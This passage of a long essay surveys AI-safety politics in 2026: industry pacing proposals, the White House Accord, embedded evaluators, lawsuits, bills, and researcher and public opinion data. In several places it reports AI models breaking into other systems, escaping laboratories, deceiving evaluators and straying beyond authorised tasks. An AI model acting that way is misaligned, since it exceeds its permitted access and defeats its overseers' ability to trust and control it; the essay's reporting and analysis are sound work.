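1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Some of this needs government support, since agreements between competitors can break the law.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that they keep it.

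Anthropic committed only to the first step. The other two depend on it, because a limit on progress is of little use if nobody can tell whether a company is exceeding it.

Amodei also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. He said the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought that current models had made safety research far more productive, and that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger. People who signed the 2023 letter could answer that laws and international agreements also take years, and that the years since the letter have been lost.

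The essay was a marked change of tone. In January, Amodei (2026) had warned against "doomerism" in *The Adolescence of Technology* and complained that some of the least sensible voices had dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024 by demanding extreme action without evidence. In the autumn, he still opposed a full halt.

### Doubts from the White House and from critics

Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's essay, but Trump was less impressed and the next day played down the need for his administration to check AI development, though he accepted that some regulation was necessary. Vice-President Vance, who had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris in 2025, later praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

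Independent critics had different objections. Dave Karpf, who has long analysed the manifestos of technology executives, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he asked why the industry should police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it now wanted to slow. He advised readers to take Amodei's writing just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power. Amodei's plan does give governments a role, but in the only step he could take immediately, Anthropic chose the evaluators.

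In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the journalist Carl Franzen (2026) argues that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value it, and that if it didn't, people could fight back with comparably powerful AIs. The first claim conflicts with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The second works only if those other AIs are aligned, and by Hubinger's account Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Franzen's claim that people will use AI to hurt other people is more defensible, because it requires no assumption about an AI's goals.

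### What the companies and governments then did

Between late September and early December, companies, campaigners and politicians took or proposed the following steps. They differ most in who could undo them.

| Step | Is it binding? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI shelves a model (September) | No. OpenAI applied its own standard and can change it |
| White House Accord (29 September) | No. The pledges are voluntary |
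| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI (October and November) | Only through agreements the companies chose to make |
| Lawsuit by Public Citizen and others (12 November) | Only if a court rules for them |
| Anthropic's training delay (30 November) | No. Anthropic can end it |
| OpenAI's proposed limits on capability (30 November) | No. Other companies would first have to agree |
| Three bills in Congress | Not unless Congress passes one |

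OpenAI took the first step by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, Reuters reported on 28 September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief and a signatory of the July letter, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks its users had authorised. Researchers had rarely been able to win such a decision from an employer, and OpenAI made it while competing hard with Anthropic. The company released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

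OpenAI soon lost the credit it had earned. On 29 September the *New York Times* reported that its executives had dismissed internal safety warnings they received months before the break-ins.

### The White House Accord

On the same day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (Musk's company, now owned by SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The companies also promised to work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Trump called the agreement "morally binding". His adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility, while Amodei called it only "a start".

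The politics of AI regulation had changed since the spring of 2025, when the House voted to stop states from enforcing AI laws. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken a week before the signing, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought it would be good to slow AI development. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), which reported the poll, also says that congressional elections were five weeks away and that local opposition to data centres was already a problem for Republicans. The agreement let Trump respond to these concerns without imposing any rules on companies whose executives had helped to fund his political allies.

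Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). American government documents therefore now use the phrase for AI in general rather than in Bostrom's sense.

On 4 October Trump named a task force, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*. It adopted its charter in the middle of the month, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The Accord itself had set no deadlines. The task force and the six companies agreed on some on 3 December:

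- By 31 December 2026 each company will form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027 each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This requirement responds directly to the July incidents. But a company that hires its own auditor and writes its own standards has a lot of influence over the result, and the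 companies' patchy record on their voluntary promises of 2023 is discouraging.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The most detailed new commitment was the one Amodei had made in September. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, now had access similar to that of its own employees. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compared them to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works on an agreed range of questions and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

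This is a clear improvement on 2023, when Paul Christiano's centre never had access to the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released. An evaluator inside the company can watch how the company trains a model and may notice if it breaks a promise. But the comparison with bank examiners is generous, because an examiner works for a regulator with legal powers over the bank, whereas METR's staff are there at Anthropic's invitation. Amodei partly conceded this by asking governments to require the same of every leading company. METR's close personal ties to the AI companies are another reason to want evaluators from outside the AI-risk community.

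### The proposals of 30 November

On 30 November the leaders of both companies published proposals for slowing development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a generally slower pace at the frontier. He still considered a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and he thought people could build it safely.

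Anthropic also announced voluntary measures. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and paused the release of new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. If every model helps to build the next, this adds two weeks to each round of development.

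*Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a median estimate that delaying this training by six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during the delay, and its competitors do not have to wait. The group's model relies on many uncertain assumptions, but the estimate illustrates why the July signatories wanted a joint arrangement. The delay may matter more as an example, if other companies follow it.

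Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing their safeguards are adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's published principles had left out the Charter's promise to stop competing with a careful rival. The new proposal restored some of that idea in a different form.

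Any such limit needs a measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which states how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p),

where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that gives every actual next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives it a one-in-five chance has a perplexity of 5. Lower figures mean better prediction.

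Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to cooperate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. It would also push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting text. Lawmakers had run into the same problem with thresholds based on computing power.

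### A lawsuit and three bills

Public Citizen, an American consumer-rights group, and other non-profits did not trust voluntary measures, and on 12 November they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models. *Claims Journal* reports that they cite warnings from the companies' own leaders about the threat to humanity. Such warnings may bring publicity, but they can also become evidence against the people who give them. In its draft prospectus for selling shares to the public, Anthropic also warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

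In Congress, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how far they go:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, as the government had already done informally in June.
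- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

The third comes closest to Amodei's outline and would make METR's invited evaluators more like bank examiners. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028, well after the period in which Amodei expects agents to become able to take over the internet.

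### Which AI-ethics concerns gained attention

Some demands of AI-ethics researchers made progress in these months. Timnit Gebru and others had told European lawmakers in 2023 that a model's original developer should answer for its flaws, and the liability rule in the SAFE AI Act follows the same principle. "Gender Shades", by Joy Buolamwini and Gebru, had shown what outsiders can find by testing a company's product, and six of the most powerful technology companies promised to hire outside auditors. Karpf's question about who should control the technology, an AI-ethics question about power, reached many more readers after Amodei proposed slowing down.

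The Pope gave another of these arguments a large audience. On 30 October he told AI scientists that granting AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic World News. Gebru and Emily Bender had objected to talk of "powerful digital minds" for a similar reason. The Pope also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight, and called for institutions to put existing ethical principles into practice.

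Data centres also became a bigger political issue, but the objections came from communities concerned about electricity demand and utility bills. On the day of the Accord, Trump repeated his support for building data centres quickly.

Discrimination, surveillance and the treatment of data workers received little attention. The July letter mentions none of them. Under the deadlines agreed in December, a company must check whether its models break into computers, but not whether they reject job applicants because of their race. An auditor could examine both, but only if asked. The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act might help a rejected applicant if a court accepted biased scoring as an unintended action against a third party. AlgorithmWatch and Gebru continued to argue in 2026 that the industry's warnings drew attention away from such harms.

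Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) took a middle position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they argue that AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on its capabilities. They want institutional reform and consider societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. For example, a hospital that can keep working through a cyberattack is better off whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign state or an escaped model.

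Almost every step since September has instead focused on a few companies' models. Resilience could bring the two communities' concerns together, because a court or welfare office that can catch a program's mistakes is also better protected against more dangerous systems. Narayanan had made a related point about COMPAS and the courts that used it.

The European Union published the law delaying most of its requirements for hiring and credit software on 24 July, two days after the news of OpenAI's breach. Legislators had already agreed on the delay, so the breach did not cause it. But the timing was especially awkward for people who wanted rules on present harms, because the attention that followed the breach went to models that escape from laboratories, with little for software that ranks job applicants.

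## How far the concerns spread, and what drove the change

The events of 2026 brought the two communities' concerns to people in power. Surveys, staff counts and budgets, though each is incomplete, give a better idea of how many others share those concerns than letters and headlines do.

### What AI researchers think

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an early survey of expert opinion on superintelligence, conducted in 2012–13, when some people feared it and others dismissed it as science fiction. The experts put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three, but the sample included people who already took the idea seriously.

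The longest series comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, who had questioned part of Bostrom's argument in 2015. Her team surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, compare the first three surveys:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
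| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Chance that human-level AI has an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as extinction | median 5% | median 5%, mean 14% | median 5%, mean 9% |
| Chance that AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | not asked | median 5%, mean 15.7% | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| The same, through human inability to control AI | not asked | median 10%, mean 20.5% | median 10%, mean 19.4% |
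| Year by which machines have an even chance of beating people at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

The full wording of the second outcome is "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each person answered only some of the questions, and in 2022 just 149 people answered the one about this outcome.

The median is the middle answer when the answers are ranked, and the mean is their total divided by the number of people. Suppose seven researchers answer 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 75 percent. The median is 5 percent, because three answers are lower and three are higher. The mean is 113 ÷ 7, or about 16 percent, and about two-thirds of it comes from the one person who answered 75. A journalist can therefore correctly report either figure for the same group.

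The answers also depend on the wording. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI of any kind, yet researchers asked about loss of control gave a median twice as high. Grace's team assigned the questions at random, so the most likely reason is that people find a danger more plausible when they're given a cause. The team mentions a related study in which college graduates' estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked.

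Such figures are poor forecasts, but repeating the same question can show whether opinion has changed. Researchers' estimates of the risk of extinction hardly moved. The median was 5 percent six years before ChatGPT and again in October 2023, five months after the extinction statement. Over the same period, their estimated date for human-level AI became 14 years earlier. In 2023, between 41 and 51 percent of them, depending on the wording, gave extinction or similar disempowerment at least a 10 percent chance. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the answers to the 2024 survey as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

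Support for safety research grew. In 2016, 49 percent of respondents thought society should give it higher priority. That share rose to 69 percent by 2022 and 70 percent in 2023.

### Criticism of the surveys

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the 2023 survey may have overstated how worried researchers are. Most of the people Grace's team invited did not answer, and worried researchers may have been more willing to take part.

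AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that the team paid respondents to attract people with no special interest, and that about 95 percent of those who answered one question reached the end. Its best evidence is that the median was also 5 percent among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Committed AI-risk researchers therefore can't explain the median, though they may have raised the mean.

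Self-selection can skew survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience of an event at Harvard was asked nearly the same question, and that their median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 percent.

Many skilled machine-learning researchers know little about the basic ideas of AI safety, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Individual estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI range from effectively zero, by Yann LeCun, to 99 percent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

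A team at University College London got very different results when it asked researchers in more than 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam sorted 3,718 answers by subject in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Only 3.4 percent named existential risk, and another 4 percent named alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common concern, at 10.6 percent. According to AI Impacts, only 4 percent of the researchers invited to this survey replied.

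The two surveys are compatible, because someone who gives extinction a 5 percent chance may still worry most about fraud or propaganda, which are already happening. The London survey also doesn't show that researchers had adopted the AI-ethics community's main concerns instead, since bias came up in 4.5 percent of answers, privacy in 4 percent and the concentration of power in 3.9 percent. When Grace's team let people choose any number of dangers from a list in 2023, 86 percent considered false information such as deepfakes a substantial or extreme concern, and 71 percent said the same of worsening economic inequality.

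Opinion about the pace of AI may have changed recently. In 2023, 35 percent of respondents said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38 percent preferred faster progress. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier models. The two surveys used different questions, so the size of any shift is uncertain.

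### Staff, papers and applicants

Stephen McAleese, who writes on LessWrong, estimated that about 400 people worked full time on AI risk in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. The totals are rough because he added up staff organisation by organisation, guessing where he had to. By his estimates, the field nearly tripled in three years but remained smaller than the staff of many universities.

Interest grew much faster than the number of jobs. According to Transformer, applications to the MATS training programme rose about twentyfold in three years, and getting in is now almost as hard as getting into Harvard.

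Nobody has published a comparable count for AI ethics, whose researchers are spread across law schools, sociology departments and companies. The closest substitute is participation in FAccT, the field's main conference. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) reports 224 papers from 2018 to 2021 and 918 authors, reviewers and organisers. Many of these people worked mainly on something else, so the figure doesn't show that AI ethics had twice as many researchers as AI risk.

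Laufer and colleagues also asked the 918 for their criticisms, and 60 replied. They complained of excessive ties to industry and a preference for the mathematics of fairness over governance. Of the 54 who described their politics, none chose "conservative" or "libertarian". The sample is tiny, but it suggests that insularity was a problem for AI-ethics researchers as well as AI-risk researchers.

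### Money

In 2014 organisations working on AI safety spent about $1.75 million, according to an estimate by Sebastian Farquhar of the Centre for Effective Altruism. By 2016 their spending had reached $6.6 million. Open Philanthropy gave $330 million between its first AI grant in 2015 and October 2023, an average of about $40 million a year. Its successor, Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024, or roughly $100 million a year. Large single grants, such as the $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, raise these averages.

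The big American foundations later pledged money on a similar scale. In November 2023 ten of them, including Ford and MacArthur, promised more than $200 million for AI in the public interest. In October 2025 a partly different group of ten launched Humanity AI, a fund of $500 million over five years. That is also $100 million a year, but this is a pledge rather than actual spending, and the fund covers education and culture as well as the subjects AI-ethics researchers study.

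Both sums are tiny compared with spending on AI itself. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together made about $400 billion in capital investments in 2025, largely in data centres and chips. Coefficient Giving's yearly rate is about 0.025 percent of that. The comparison leaves out AI companies' spending on their own safety and ethics teams, which they do not publish.

### What the public thinks

The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release. It jumped to 52 percent by August 2023, then stayed almost level, at 51 percent in 2024 and 50 percent in June 2025.

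Pew's question measures general unease, which may have nothing to do with extinction. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, quote a truck driver in Minnesota whose main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He could have been among the 64 percent in their poll who thought AI was developing too fast, even if he had never thought about superintelligence. Pew has also found that just over half of Americans are highly concerned about bias in AI decisions.

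Polls on extinction itself seldom repeat their wording. An exception is Monmouth University's. In 2015, 44 percent of Americans were worried that intelligent machines could one day threaten the human race's existence, and in January 2023 it was 55 percent. Later polls used other questions:

- In October 2025, 53 percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, in a YouGov survey of 1,770 adults that SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes.
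- In September 2026, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk of this, in a Public First poll of 2,064 adults for Politico. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) adds that the figure was 70 percent among people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60 percent among Trump voters.

A person can see a moderate risk of something without thinking it likely, so these figures do not show a rise of ten points in a year.

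What people say they want done about AI depends on the options a poll gives them. When Public First offered two, 48 percent chose a pause in development and 31 percent wanted it to continue. In the same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not to stop it.

People can also tell a pollster that controlling AI is important without ranking it above other issues. In the poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, about eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, and most considered the environment and economic growth highly important too. Gallup makes people choose by asking Americans to name the country's most important problem without giving them a list, and until at least 2025 hardly anyone named AI. The YouGov survey also found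 that 85 percent of people who use chatbots consider them at least somewhat helpful.

### Four explanations and their timing

Campaigning by the two communities is one possible cause of the change. The others are progress in AI, endorsement by famous scientists and company leaders, and visible incidents. If only one of them had been at work, concern should have risen at a particular time:

| Cause | When concern should have risen |
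|---|---|
| Organising | Gradually from about 2014, beginning with researchers |
| Progress in AI | After striking new systems, above all ChatGPT in November 2022 |
| Endorsement | After May 2023, and again in September 2026 |
| Incidents | After "Machine Bias" in 2016, Bing's threats in February 2023 and the break-ins of July 2026 |

Organising is the explanation that best fits the change among researchers. Their support for safety research rose by 20 points between 2016 and the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, the public warnings or any incident involving a widely known chatbot. AI improved a great deal in those years, but researchers' forecast for when human-level AI would arrive moved by only one year, so they can't have changed their minds because they thought it was getting closer. Meanwhile, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the grants that began in 2015 had turned safety into ordinary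 technical work. However, the surveys' definition of safety research was broad, and some of the new supporters may have wanted more reliable software rather than protection from superintelligence.

Pew found that public concern about AI barely changed between 2021 and December 2022, despite eight years of conferences, letters and audits. It then rose sharply over the next eight months. ChatGPT is the obvious explanation, but the pause letter, Geoffrey Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement all came in the same period, so Pew's surveys can't separate the effect of advances in AI from the effect of prominent people endorsing the concerns.

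Monmouth's January 2023 poll helps a little because it came before all three. Worry that AI threatens human existence was already 11 points higher than in 2015, so the warnings of 2023 can't have caused that increase. Progress in AI alone doesn't explain the change either. Models improved enormously between August 2023 and June 2025, while Pew's figure fell slightly. People seem to have reacted much more to first being able to try a capable system than to the better ones that followed, perhaps because most of those inclined to worry were already worried.

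The eminent signatories of the extinction statement had little visible effect on researchers' private beliefs, since the median estimate of the danger did not change after the statement, but they probably made it easier for researchers to discuss extinction openly. David Krueger recalled that the subject had been taboo for most of his career. If thousands of researchers already gave extinction a 5 percent chance, as the 2022 survey suggests, the signatures of Hinton and Yoshua Bengio showed them that speaking up would not end their careers. The British prime minister and the president of the European Commission, who both cited the statement, could also refer to its eminent signatories.

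Insiders' warnings reached far more people in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's resignation post got over 110 million views on X within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). In a Public First poll of Americans the following week, about half thought that AI leaders who warned of extinction meant what they said, and 26 percent considered it marketing. The leaders' commercial interest thus made their warnings less credible, but it didn't lead most people to disbelieve them.

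The effect of incidents is harder to judge. The July break-ins came weeks before those warnings, and Dario Amodei cited one break-in as a reason for his warning, so the autumn polls reflect both the break-ins and the warnings. Insiders were already worried before the break-ins. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks, though the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 gave the same danger as their reason for wanting a way to slow down, and their statement does not mention the break-ins. The incidents did clearly affect policy, since the companies' December commitments require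 controls against models that enter other people's systems.

In AI ethics, incidents often came to light because people organised to expose them. COMPAS had been scoring defendants for years before ProPublica counted its errors, and Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had to build a test to expose errors in facial-analysis software. A model that breaks into a company makes news by itself, but a biased score harms people one at a time, and usually nobody can see the pattern until someone collects the data.

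### Would the ideas have spread anyway?

A sceptic can argue that the AI-risk community made little difference. *2001: A Space Odyssey* showed a computer killing its crew in 1968, and *The Terminator* followed in 1984 and *The Matrix* in 1999. On this view, people who had grown up with these films would have become afraid of AI once machines could hold a conversation, even without Bostrom's book or Open Philanthropy's money. Companies would also have worked to make models obedient, because customers don't want a chatbot that threatens them.

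This argument is largely persuasive for public opinion. In Monmouth's 2015 poll, 44 percent were already worried that AI could threaten the human race's existence, when the AI-risk community consisted of a few small institutes and a new grants programme. *Superintelligence* had been a bestseller, but most Americans had not read it. Films alone can't explain why worry increased, because they had been available for decades, but films and ChatGPT together could.

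The argument is much weaker for government policy. People who knew about AI risk only from films like *The Terminator* would not have asked companies to report whether a model evades oversight through deception, or to say in advance which abilities would make them hold a model back. The first requirement appeared in President Biden's executive order, and the second spread from Paul Christiano's small laboratory to the companies and then to the EU's Code of Practice. When governments suddenly wanted experts on advanced AI in 2023, the AI-risk community had already spent years training and paying them. AI-ethics researchers had prepared in the same way. Their concerns, such as unequal false positive rates, had not come from films either, and their work went into the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights before ChatGPT was released.

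Some of the people who warned about AI also contributed to its progress by helping to found OpenAI and build its models. So even if ChatGPT did more than any campaign to alarm the public, the AI-risk community was partly responsible.
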